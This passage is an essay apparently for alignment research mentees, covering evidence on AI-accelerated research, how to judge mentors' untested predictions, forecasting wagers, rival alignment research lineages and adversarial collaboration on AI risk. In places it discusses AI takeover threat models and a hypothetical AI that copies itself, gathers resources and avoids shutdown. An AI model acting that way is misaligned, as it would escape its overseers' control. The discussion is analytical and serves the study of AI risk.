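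The most direct evidence came on 5 November, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

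This is good evidence of an acceleration but weaker evidence about its cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80%. Staff polls in which people reported working 12 times as fast add little, and METR considered them very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further caveats from METR, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but had little confidence in that conclusion. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant capabilities were getting harder to measure.

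Even if we were certain that the pace had doubled, we still wouldn't know *k*. The pace could double once because engineers everywhere adopted coding agents, and then level off. In the toy model with *k* = 1.5, it keeps doubling, each time sooner. Anthropic's computing power was also still growing, so METR's result doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating if that growth stopped.

The finding counts against the old assumption that a single project would take off before anyone noticed, because research sped up measurably while people still directed it. Christiano predicted roughly this in 2018, though the time left before full automation may be much shorter than "slow takeoff" suggests.

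Forecasters who have seen this evidence still disagree. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance of an explosion producing AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at over 50%. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, people start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not resolve their disagreement, and an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out beforehand.

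### The evidence on a single AI

Almost none of this evidence concerns whether a single AI would pull ahead of the rest. METR studied one company, so it could not measure that company's lead over its rivals. OpenAI has also reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. If several companies automate research at about the same time, a fast takeoff becomes more likely, but a single AI pulling ahead becomes, if anything, less likely.

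Christiano's views show that how fast takeoff will be and whether a single AI will drive it are separate questions. He is the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, and he has become much more worried about speed without adopting the picture of one AI in a basement. He now gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026) attributes the danger to an out-of-control swarm that could number billions of agents.

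A mentee whose mentor cites the METR report in support of the single-AI model should therefore ask for evidence on different questions. How many months separate the leading companies on the same tests, and is that gap growing? How soon do rivals reproduce a new method? When copies of one model get conflicting instructions, do they cooperate with each other or follow the people who instructed them? Outsiders can already study the last question with models that anyone can download.

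## Judging a mentor whose predictions have not been tested

A mentor's claims about advanced AI may take years to confirm or refute, but a mentee in a ten-week fellowship has to decide before then how far to trust the mentor's sense of which problems matter. Philosophers who study expertise have asked how a non-expert can make such a decision.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), considers a novice who hears two experts disagree. He lists five things the novice could look at:

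- the experts' arguments, including how well they answer each other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their degrees and credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence novices have for judging experts. Few people can check the astronomy behind an eclipse forecast, but anyone in the right town on the right day can see whether the sky goes dark. Someone who keeps getting these forecasts right must know something that novices don't.

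Most of alignment theory's central claims have not reached their day yet. That weakens the other kinds of evidence too, though not equally.

Credentials lose the most value as evidence when predictions are untested, because they depend on somebody's track record. Goldman reasons that if experts have proved themselves and then train others, the students probably have similar skills. This reasoning doesn't apply to a lineage whose founder has no tested successes, however many students it trains. A recommendation from within the lineage can show that a student has mastered its teachings, but not that those teachings are correct.

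Arguments can still help a novice judge experts. A novice who can't check two experts' premises may notice that one answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a sign of greater expertise, though an inconclusive one. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can produce them. A mentor who has given the same talk thirty times will sound fluent to a new student whether or not the talk is right.

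Mentees have an advantage over Goldman's novice. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later philosophy paper, distinguishes between deciding whom to believe by assessing the issue yourself and by assessing the people. It calls the first extremely unpromising for a novice, because experts have so much more training. But a mentee who can follow a proof or rerun an experiment can do some of both.

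When a mentor's predictions are untested, the mentor's interests are the most usable evidence, since a newcomer can often find out about them. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A mentee can ask who funds the mentor and what the mentor would lose if the framing were wrong. This helps less when everyone in a field has the same interest. Most alignment researchers have jobs because somebody thinks AI is dangerous, so comparing them with one another won't reveal any bias this causes.

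Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement gives a novice no more evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

### When only experts can recognise experts

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen asks what happens in fields where nearly all of this evidence is missing. He calls a field subtle if non-experts cannot test whether work in it is good. Particle physics is probably subtle, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so an outsider has an indirect reason to trust the physicists.

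Nguyen takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who called it indirect calibration. In Goldman's account of Kitcher, a scientist first judges some colleagues by comparing their opinions with her own, then relies on the ones she trusts to judge people whose work she can't assess herself. Nguyen applies this reasoning to whole fields.

A cognitive island is a field that is subtle and also isolated, which means that no field with a public test depends on it. Only experts can tell who is an expert in such a field. Nguyen suggests that morality and aesthetics are likely islands, and that philosophy may be one too. He also describes a "cognitive swamp", where tests and links to other fields exist but are hard to find or interpret. His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash.

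The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that expert moral advice is useless, because novices can't identify the experts and experts don't need the advice. Nguyen replies that most people are somewhere in between. He imagines an academic adviser who keeps challenging his considered judgments with new arguments. After thinking them over, he usually finds the adviser's arguments better than his own, and his earlier views come to seem naive. He then has a reason to rate the adviser above himself, even in a field with no independent test of expertise.

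Many mentees will recognise that experience, and it is good evidence if their own judgment was already roughly sound. But they use that same judgment to decide which arguments are better. A student might arrive convinced that the only serious danger is a single utility maximizer, read widely, find most writers irrelevant, and choose the mentor who explains that danger most convincingly. Each week the mentor improves the student's arguments and the student trusts the mentor more, even if the conviction is wrong and the student is getting better at defending a mistake.

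Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. It can form when people rely on experts to check their beliefs, use those same beliefs to choose the experts, and have no independent way to detect failure. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. He considers the remedy of listening to everyone equally, which Bert Baumgaertner had tested in computer models. It worked only in models where confident people were more often right. Otherwise it spread whichever beliefs people held most stubbornly. Nguyen sees no simple solution when people truly have no independent check.

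Islands also have no neutral judges. Two people with different views will choose different experts, or rank the same experts differently. A training programme therefore can't settle a dispute between two lineages by asking the field's leading figures, because the lineages disagree about who those are.

### How far alignment theory fits

Outsiders can check parts of alignment theory by verifying proofs and rerunning experiments. They have more difficulty judging whether researchers chose the right things to prove or measure, and people who disagree about that will also disagree about which researchers have good judgment.

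Alignment theory has many links to fields whose claims can be tested, but many of these links don't support it, because alignment theorists mostly borrow results from those fields rather than supply them. The reactor supports particle physics because engineers used the physicists' results and the reactor worked. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is sound, but that is little evidence that alignment theorists were right to apply it to AI. A link would support a framing if engineers relied on the framing to build something, people using other framings had advised against it, and outsiders could see that it worked. A prompt that makes a language model accept shutdown doesn't yet meet that standard, because instruction-following explains the result equally well.

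So alignment theory is closer to Nguyen's swamp. Tests exist, but they are slow, indirect, and take some skill to interpret. A swamp is better than an island because a mentee who starts from a mistaken view can still encounter contrary evidence, though that may take longer than a fellowship.

### Five checks on a mentor

*Evaluating expertise* distinguishes a "black box" assessment of an expert, which looks only at past accuracy, from a "clear box" assessment, which looks at how the expert reasons. The clear box assessment is useful when the expert's record is short or missing. A third option is to ask other experts, and a mentee can do a little of each.

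You can start with the mentor's work in fields where others can check it, such as machine learning results that have been reproduced or mathematics that outsiders have verified. Nguyen argues that if a friend's moral judgment is good wherever you can assess it, you have some reason to trust it where you can't. The same applies to a mentor, provided the skills are related. A record of careful proofs is better evidence that the next proof will be careful than that its assumptions are right, as Alex Turner found with his own theorems about power-seeking.

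The mentee can next score the mentor's forecasts on related questions. If the mentor has published none, the mentee can ask for ten that will resolve during the fellowship, such as whether a coming model will pass a certain test or whether the mentee's own experiment will work.

Suppose the mentor gives each of the ten a probability of 80%, and five come true. If the real hit rate is 80%, the chance of exactly five hits is 252 × 0.8⁵ × 0.2⁵, or about 2.6%, where 252 is the number of ways to choose five forecasts out of ten. If the real hit rate is 50%, the chance is 252 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 24.6%. The result is therefore about 9.3 times more likely with a real hit rate of 50% than with one of 80%.

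That figure is a likelihood ratio, so it multiplies the mentee's prior odds. A mentee who considers only these two hit rates and starts out 80% confident in the higher one has prior odds of 1 to 4 on the lower one. Multiplying by 9.3 gives odds of 9.3 to 4, so the mentee should now be about 70% confident that the mentor's "80%" predictions come true 50% of the time.

Ten forecasts are few enough for details to matter a lot:

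| Forecasts that come true | How many times likelier at a 50% hit rate than at 80% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 0.6 |

Each extra hit divides the ratio by four, so mentor and mentee should agree beforehand on what counts as a hit. The calculation also treats the forecasts as independent. If all five misses happened because one company delayed one model, they are closer to a single miss, which gives a ratio of only 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

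It also helps to look up the mentor's changes of mind in old posts and drafts rather than ask about them, because people can sincerely misremember how their ideas developed, as Wassermann did with the origins of his own blood test. Richard Ngo's note that he no longer trusted two of his definitions is a good example of what to look for, because he specified what had changed and what hadn't. On questions this hard, a long career without any such note more likely means that the mentor doesn't revise, or doesn't revise in public, than that the mentor was right all along. Frequent changes are no better than none if they only follow what is popular in the field.

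The next step is to ask researchers from other lineages what they think of the mentor's work. Goldman's analysis shows why their opinion can outweigh that of many students. An endorsement is evidence to the extent that the endorser is more likely to give it when the work is sound than when it isn't. If students would endorse their mentor either way, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1/1 = 1, and the combined ratio for fifty such students is still 1. The ratio is also 1 if students reject some of their mentor's claims but endorse 80% of the true ones and 80% of the false ones, since 0.8/0.8 = 1.

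Now suppose a rival would endorse the work with probability 0.6 if it is sound and 0.2 if it is not. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3, which raises a mentee's confidence that the work is sound from 50% to 75%. A refusal has a ratio of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, which lowers that confidence from 50% to 33%.

A more hostile rival might endorse only 6% of the lineage's sound work and 2% of its unsound work. Praise from this person also has a ratio of 3, but a refusal has a ratio of 0.94/0.98, so it provides almost no evidence. Since the mentee has to guess all these probabilities, it is useful to ask how often this rival has praised anything from the mentor's side.

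The philosopher John Pollock objected to Goldman that experts deserve a presumption of independence. Goldman replied that two people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person, which is roughly what defines a lineage. But some students' agreement does deserve weight. Goldman allows that someone who heard the mentor's reasons, thought of objections the mentor had missed, and found answers to them has partly independent grounds for agreeing. So does a former student who moved to another lineage and still defends the old work.

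Finally, the mentee should ask what would change the mentor's view. The answer should include a specific observation, a date, and roughly how much the view would change; "strong evidence" is too vague. If nothing in the next two years could change the mentor's view, the mentee should know that before spending those years on the mentor's agenda.

### Garfinkel's assessment of Yudkowsky

The best-known attempt to judge an alignment theorist by his record is Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel worried that people, and newcomers especially, were adopting this estimate because of who held it. He argued that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it for a long time. He gave six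 examples:

| Example | Garfinkel's criticism | Can a newcomer check it? |
|---|---|---|
| By 1999, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | It did not happen | Yes |
| In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not happen | Yes |
| In 2008, he expected a few programmers with little computing power to set off a sudden takeoff | Progress has needed huge amounts of computing power and data | Partly |
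| By the early 2010s, he treated the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive | The arguments had important gaps | Only by judging the arguments |
| In 2016, he rested an introduction to AI risk on a coherence argument | Such arguments imply little about how AI will behave | Only by judging the arguments |
| He has not publicly taken account of this record | Someone who had would deserve more trust | Partly, by reading a great deal |

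Only two of the six are failed forecasts that anyone can verify. Yudkowsky was about 20 when he finished the essay on nanotechnology, and he has since disavowed everything he wrote before 2003. Garfinkel includes it anyway because Yudkowsky's old belief resembles his current one. Both are confident and unusual predictions that a new technology will soon kill everyone. That is a fair reason to give the essay some weight, though a mentee judging a 45-year-old mentor would probably want more recent evidence.

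The examples about arguments require readers to decide whether the arguments were weak. Garfinkel acknowledges this and tells anyone who finds his criticisms unfair to disregard that part of the record. This is an instance of Nguyen's problem. Readers who accept coherence arguments will see no mistake in Yudkowsky's use of them, while those who reject them will see overconfidence, so both will keep roughly the same opinion of him.

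Garfinkel also calls his examples cherry-picked and says that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thinks selecting examples is normally bad practice, but fair when people already hold someone in very high regard and that person often points to his own successes. I think that is right for a limited purpose, since a few bad misses can refute the belief that someone hardly ever misses. But they can't establish a hit rate, because nobody has counted the hits. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time will still miss about 20 of every 100 forecasts, enough to fill a list three times as long as Garfinkel's.

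Garfinkel did some of the things he criticizes Yudkowsky for not doing. He admitted that he had not fully read several of the works he discussed, and said there was about a 50% chance he would eventually want to correct something. He later added a link at the top of the post to his reflections on what it got right and wrong.

### Originality and calibration

Ngo replied in the comments that Garfinkel had measured the wrong thing. Yudkowsky had early insights in a field that hardly existed, and for people who do that, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry." He argued that researchers with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made a big claim. He thinks deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that the exact probabilities matter much less.

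Garfinkel answered that Yudkowsky can be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. People had already agreed to take AI risk seriously, he said, and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was nearer 5% or 99%.

Ngo would correct for overconfidence and then defer to the corrected view. If Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the claims behind his research agenda and other researchers put them at 10%, then halving his figure to 45% and giving it 30% of the weight yields 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. This is only twice the 10% one would get by ignoring him, and Ngo thought a factor of two seldom changes a decision in a field with so much uncertainty.

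Shah disagreed, at least for people who have to make decisions now. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. A funder who believed that would think preventing a pandemic that would end humanity matters in only one case out of 10,000, since AI kills everyone in the rest. A funder who put the risk at 50% would think it matters in half of cases, and so would value the same grant 5,000 times as much. By the end of a long exchange, the two had moved closer to agreeing that people should divide their resources among several people's recommendations, but they still disagreed about how much the exact division matters.

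A mentee faces both sorts of decision. Choosing a research question is closer to Ngo's case, because a mentor who is wrong about most things but has one new, fruitful idea may be the best person to work with. Deciding whether to leave a degree because there are only three years left is Shah's case, where the mentor's calibration matters a great deal. So it makes sense to rate a mentor separately as a source of ideas and as a source of probabilities.

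But originality needs checking too. Ngo cites the effective altruism community's strong shift toward Yudkowsky's ideas over a decade as evidence that the ideas were good. Garfinkel was not convinced. By Goldman's test, the shift is evidence only if those people would have been less likely to move had Yudkowsky been wrong. Many of them learned the subject from him or from his readers, so they might have moved anyway. People who reached similar worries independently provide stronger evidence.

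Ngo also pointed out that some people state what their own reasoning suggests, while others first adjust it towards what their colleagues think. Those who adjust will usually look better calibrated, even if they contribute nothing of their own, and a community that rewards them may end up with everyone deferring to people who are also deferring. A mentee can reduce this problem by asking the mentor for two numerical estimates, one before considering other people's opinions and one after.

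### The mathematics olympiad wager

Yudkowsky does have at least one clear win. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, who disagreed about how suddenly AI would progress, looked for a question that would resolve soon and that they would answer differently. They chose whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI that existed before the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students, would be able to win a gold medal within the contest's time limits. Christiano said 8%, after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky, who had spent less time on it, said at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022).

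Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky gave an AI a 16% chance of winning gold, and Christiano gave it 8%. If an AI won, anyone who had trusted the two equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much, which Christiano called one bit of epistemic credit. If no AI won, the ratio would be 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1 in Christiano's favour, which is roughly an eighth of a bit.

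In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. According to the announcement, which Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language.

Even this simple wager was ambiguous, because the two had sometimes spoken of an AI that existed "by the end of 2025" and sometimes of one that existed before the 2025 contest. Christiano said on the page of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he wanted the stricter reading, because that was what he had been predicting. The market resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original post reports that Christiano confirmed it.

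Yudkowsky won by a factor of two, which is a small margin, and both men had thought gold unlikely. A commenter who put it at 30%, and said this was just an intuition, beat Yudkowsky by a factor of 1.9 and Christiano by 3.75, yet nobody suggests deferring to that commenter about existential risk. Another commenter thought that most people in deep learning would have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky's 16%. If so, the result supports the ordinary opinion of machine learning researchers at least as much as it supports Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence.

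Christiano had said beforehand that the wager tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence or on whether progress is smooth in areas where many people compete. He also thought it would be reasonable for others not to update much, since neither man had thought carefully about the question.

He did well to say in advance how a loss would change his views. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and 2.3. Anyone can now ask him whether he made them, which isn't possible with most theorists.

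A longer series of wagers would give stronger evidence, since ten independent wins of the same size would multiply to a factor of about 1,000. But the two men had trouble finding even one wager. They looked for events that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could take a risk, and found no clear disagreement that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky named some events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could collect his winnings only just before the world ended.

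A mentee who tries to arrange a bet between two mentors may run into the same difficulty. If the two framings make the same predictions for the next five years, accurate forecasts about those years are evidence of a mentor's general judgment, but they give no reason to prefer that mentor's framing to the other.

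## Reading researchers from rival lineages

When track records don't show which of two framings is better, a mentee has to compare them directly. This requires learning the rival framing well enough to use it, which people entering the field aren't usually taught to do.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe that route in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads books like Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums that debate how AI will shape the future. The student decides to work on AI risk, takes a job at a tech company, and keeps reading safety papers on the same forums. So the people who persuaded the student that the problem matters also supply the research on it. Ahmed and colleagues argue that forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions reinforce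 one another and together sustain a community with its own values and methods of producing knowledge.

The student is hypothetical, though Ahmed and colleagues say many people follow a similar path. McLean asked experts to answer without deferring to others and found that the community is far from unanimous. But a newcomer who starts with *Superintelligence* learns to ask whether one AI could take over, and may spend years arguing that it couldn't.

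### Eight lineages

In 2025 Arb Research, a small consultancy, published its third annual survey of technical AI safety, which organises about 800 links. A mentee can use it to find rival lineages but not to judge them, because the surveyors spent only about two hours on each entry and say they are specialists in almost none of the subjects.

| Lineage | Unit of analysis | Stock example | What it thinks the others miss |
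|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | An idealized agent, often an embedded one | The five-and-ten problem | Our concept of an agent fails once an AI can reason about itself and change itself |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | An agent that learns from a limited set of hypotheses | A sequence in which only every second symbol follows a rule | We can't say what it means for a person and an AI to be aligned without a mathematical theory of both |
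| The Alignment Research Center's theory work | An explanation of why a neural network behaves as it does | An AI guards a diamond and could fake the camera's picture | Testing a sample of cases can miss rare disasters |
| Assistance games | A person and an AI with a shared goal that only the person knows | The off-switch game | An AI should be unsure what people want and learn it from them |
| Natural abstractions | A concept that many different minds would form | The temperature of a gas, which sums up countless molecules | We can't point an AI at a goal until we know how its concepts match ours |
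| Singular learning theory | The sets of parameters that fit the training data about equally well | A network memorizes its examples, then suddenly learns the general rule | Two networks can score the same in training and work differently inside |
| Cooperative AI | A group of agents and their incentives | The prisoner's dilemma | AI systems that are safe alone can do harm together |
| Active inference | A system and the boundary between it and its surroundings | A rat in a maze looks for a clue before it chooses an arm | Curiosity and the pursuit of goals come from one process, so an agent needs no separate reward |

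For the first seven lineages, the last column rewords the aims from the survey as complaints, more bluntly than the researchers would. Karl Friston developed active inference in neuroscience.

The survey has a framing too. On its website version, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts agendas by the problems they might help with, using a list based on one researcher's 2023 post. It calls this the "orthodox" view and lists 24 agendas under "Value is fragile and hard to specify". One of these agendas would have AI take part in good human practices instead of following a utility function. Its supporters blame many classic alignment problems on "a type error about human values", so the survey lists them as working on a problem they think is badly posed.

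### A reading procedure

1. Pick the lineage that rejects the assumption your own work needs most.
2. Read one of its founding texts and one recent text.
3. Write a table that translates its terms into yours, and mark the terms that have no translation.
4. Write down what its authors would call your main mistake.
5. Ask one of them to check what you wrote.

Suppose a mentee plans to extend the off-switch game. A cooperative AI researcher would object that the game has only one robot, but the mentee could add another. The mentee can't do without the assumption that the robot is trying to get the best result for the human. Singular learning theorists are unlikely to grant this, because they study how training settles on one of many possible networks and treat what a network has learned to pursue as something to find out.

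The second step calls for two texts because lineages change. For example, *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* applies the ideas in Demski and Garrabrant's paper to language models and expresses doubt that anyone can give strong safety guarantees for these models in time.

The mentee should also work through an example as the lineage's own students would. Singular learning theory starts from a result by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. He showed that an ideal Bayesian learner favours the region of parameters with the lowest value of

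*F* ≈ *nL* + *λ* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *L* is the average error of the best network in the region, and *λ* measures the region's complexity. Suppose a robot could learn to ask the human every time (*L* = 0.11, *λ* = 5), or to ask only when the answer is worth having (*L* = 0.10, *λ* = 15). With 1,000 examples, *F* is about 145 for the first rule and 204 for the second, so the learner favours the simpler rule although it fits slightly worse. With 100,000 examples, *F* is about 11,058 for the first and 10,173 for the second, so the learner favours the second. The switch happens at about 9,100 examples, with no change to the goal. Real networks don't learn in this ideal way, and it is an open question how well the result describes them.

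The translation table might look like this:

| Off-switch game | Singular learning theory | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: which option the robot picks | The function that the network computes | Close |
| Utility | Loss, the error that training reduces | Partial, since the network need not represent it |
| Prior: what the robot believes about the human's wishes | Prior: a probability distribution over parameters before training | Same word, different meaning |
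| The human | – | None, since people matter only through the training data |
| – | Phase transition: a sudden change in what the network has learned | None, since the robot is finished when the game starts |

The last row leads to the fourth step. Researchers in this lineage think the mentee's main mistake is to assume that the robot has the goal the designer wrote down. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the danger that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. The mentee may have a good answer, for instance that somebody still has to work out which goal to train towards.

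It helps to have someone check the summary, because even careful outsiders get things wrong. The previous edition of the survey, *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, listed the orthodox problems that one agent foundations researcher's work could help with. In a comment, the researcher removed one of them and explained that the work mostly aims to understand the problems by formalizing them, not to solve them. A mentee who shows a summary to a member of the lineage may likewise learn that it answers a question the lineage isn't asking. A stricter test is whether members would mistake the summary for something they had written themselves.

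### Writing before reading

In *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (2022), Akash and Thomas Larsen advise newcomers to write down naive hypotheses before reading all the literature, because afterwards "it can be harder to ignore the ideas and frames of others."

Two of their other traps concern inherited framings. In one, newcomers hear that alignment divides into an outer problem (choosing the right training objective) and an inner one (getting the trained system to pursue it), and they start on one half without noticing that the division is only a model. In the other, they join a senior researcher's agenda, such as infra-Bayesianism, without understanding how it would help with alignment as a whole. Akash and Larsen suggest an exercise in which a few friends propose solutions to the entire problem, break them, patch them, and repeat.

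People who write before reading will repeat known errors. Someone who thinks about shutdown for an afternoon may well propose a payoff that makes the agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues examined this idea in 2015 and found, among other problems, that such an agent has no reason to keep the button working. Rediscovering the idea takes an afternoon and teaches the mentee something, but a ten-week project built on it could be a waste. So it makes sense to write for a day or two, then read before committing to a project.

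The post relies on Akash and Larsen's observations and does not compare people who wrote first with people who read first. One commenter worried that advice against years of study would produce people who resemble existing researchers and struggle to think outside those researchers' framework. Another thought that people from established careers would avoid several of the traps but might overrate what their old field can contribute. Akash and Larsen themselves say that for each trap, some people go too far in the opposite direction.

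Most mentees have already read their mentor's work, so they can't approach a rival lineage without preconceptions. But they can still guess what its researchers will object to before reading their work. If the real objection surprises the mentees, they have probably found something that their mentor's framing made hard to see.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

Reading a rival may not change anyone's mind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an unusually thorough attempt to find out why people disagree. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people to discuss whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity doesn't recover. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). The other eleven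 were concerned about AI, and Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants debated on a forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group in which they summarised each other's views.

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The odds implied by the two medians differed by a factor of about 330 at the start and 210 at the end. Little of even this small convergence came from argument. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts attributed the change to how governments and society were responding to AI that spring, after the release of GPT-4.

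Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could list most of the other's best arguments. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, noticed that the sceptics left out the concerned group's first argument, that survival requires many things to go right, when they summarised that group's case. The sceptics' own list began with the reverse, that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

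That difference in framing can matter more than any single fact. If a catastrophe requires five independent events, each with a 50% chance, its probability is about 3%. If survival requires five such events, the probability of catastrophe is about 97%. The sceptics may therefore have understood the claims but missed the framing. This is tentative, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the argument.

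Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and would shift their views. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Cruxes couldn't be expected to move the sceptics much. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance that they will raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

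The groups agreed more about the long run. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the sceptics' median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045.

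Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of the remaining disagreement to worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with many steps more than the sceptics did. One reader of the summary objected that this isn't a general difference in worldview unless the concerned group trusts such arguments on other subjects too. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory.

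For both groups, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted peer's change of mind would signal new evidence, but they couldn't rule out conformity. A mentee whose peers all learned from the same mentor should be careful about waiting for one of them to change their mind.

These results are a poor guide to how a newcomer would respond. The researchers chose people who already disagreed strongly. The study had no comparison group, and it measured a probability instead of how people posed the problem.

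Opponents who run an experiment together may shift their views further. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars, mostly in the behavioural sciences, who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side. The sample probably makes the method look better than it is, since everyone in it had finished or nearly finished a project.

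One participant valued having to justify each choice because doing so showed which ones another team might consider arbitrary. A mentee can get the same benefit from the translation table without changing their mind about AI risk. For example, they might have to explain why the off-switch game starts with a finished robot.

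## Stating a rival view well: ideological Turing tests and steelmanning

A translation table gives a mentee a rough idea of what a rival lineage believes. The mentee can test their understanding by trying to write something that members of that lineage would think one of them had written. This is harder than steelmanning, which means constructing the strongest version of a view you don't hold, because a steelman only has to satisfy the person who made it.

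### Who judges the restatement

The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the ideological Turing test in 2011 on the blog Econlib, naming it after Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person. The economist Paul Krugman had told an interviewer that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but not vice versa. Caplan offered to test this by joining five random liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room, where liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

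The philosopher Daniel Dennett had a related standard, which he credited to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport. Before criticising people, you should restate their position so well that they say, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way." *The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) quotes this rule from Dennett's 2013 book. Next you list what you agree on and what you have learned from them, and only then do you criticise. You may improve their argument, as in steelmanning, but they decide whether it is still theirs.

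Bensinger (2022), in *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche*, argues that passing an ideological Turing test matters more than steelmanning in most disagreements. He says that what someone believes is a factual question, and that replacing that belief with a more plausible one makes it harder to understand the person and to notice mistakes. He quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who complained that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views." Bensinger wants people to describe a group's beliefs and reasoning correctly, and doesn't care whether they can imitate its jargon. His standard differs slightly from Caplan's, which requires passing as a member of the group for an hour in a chat room.

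### When a steelman turns into one's own view

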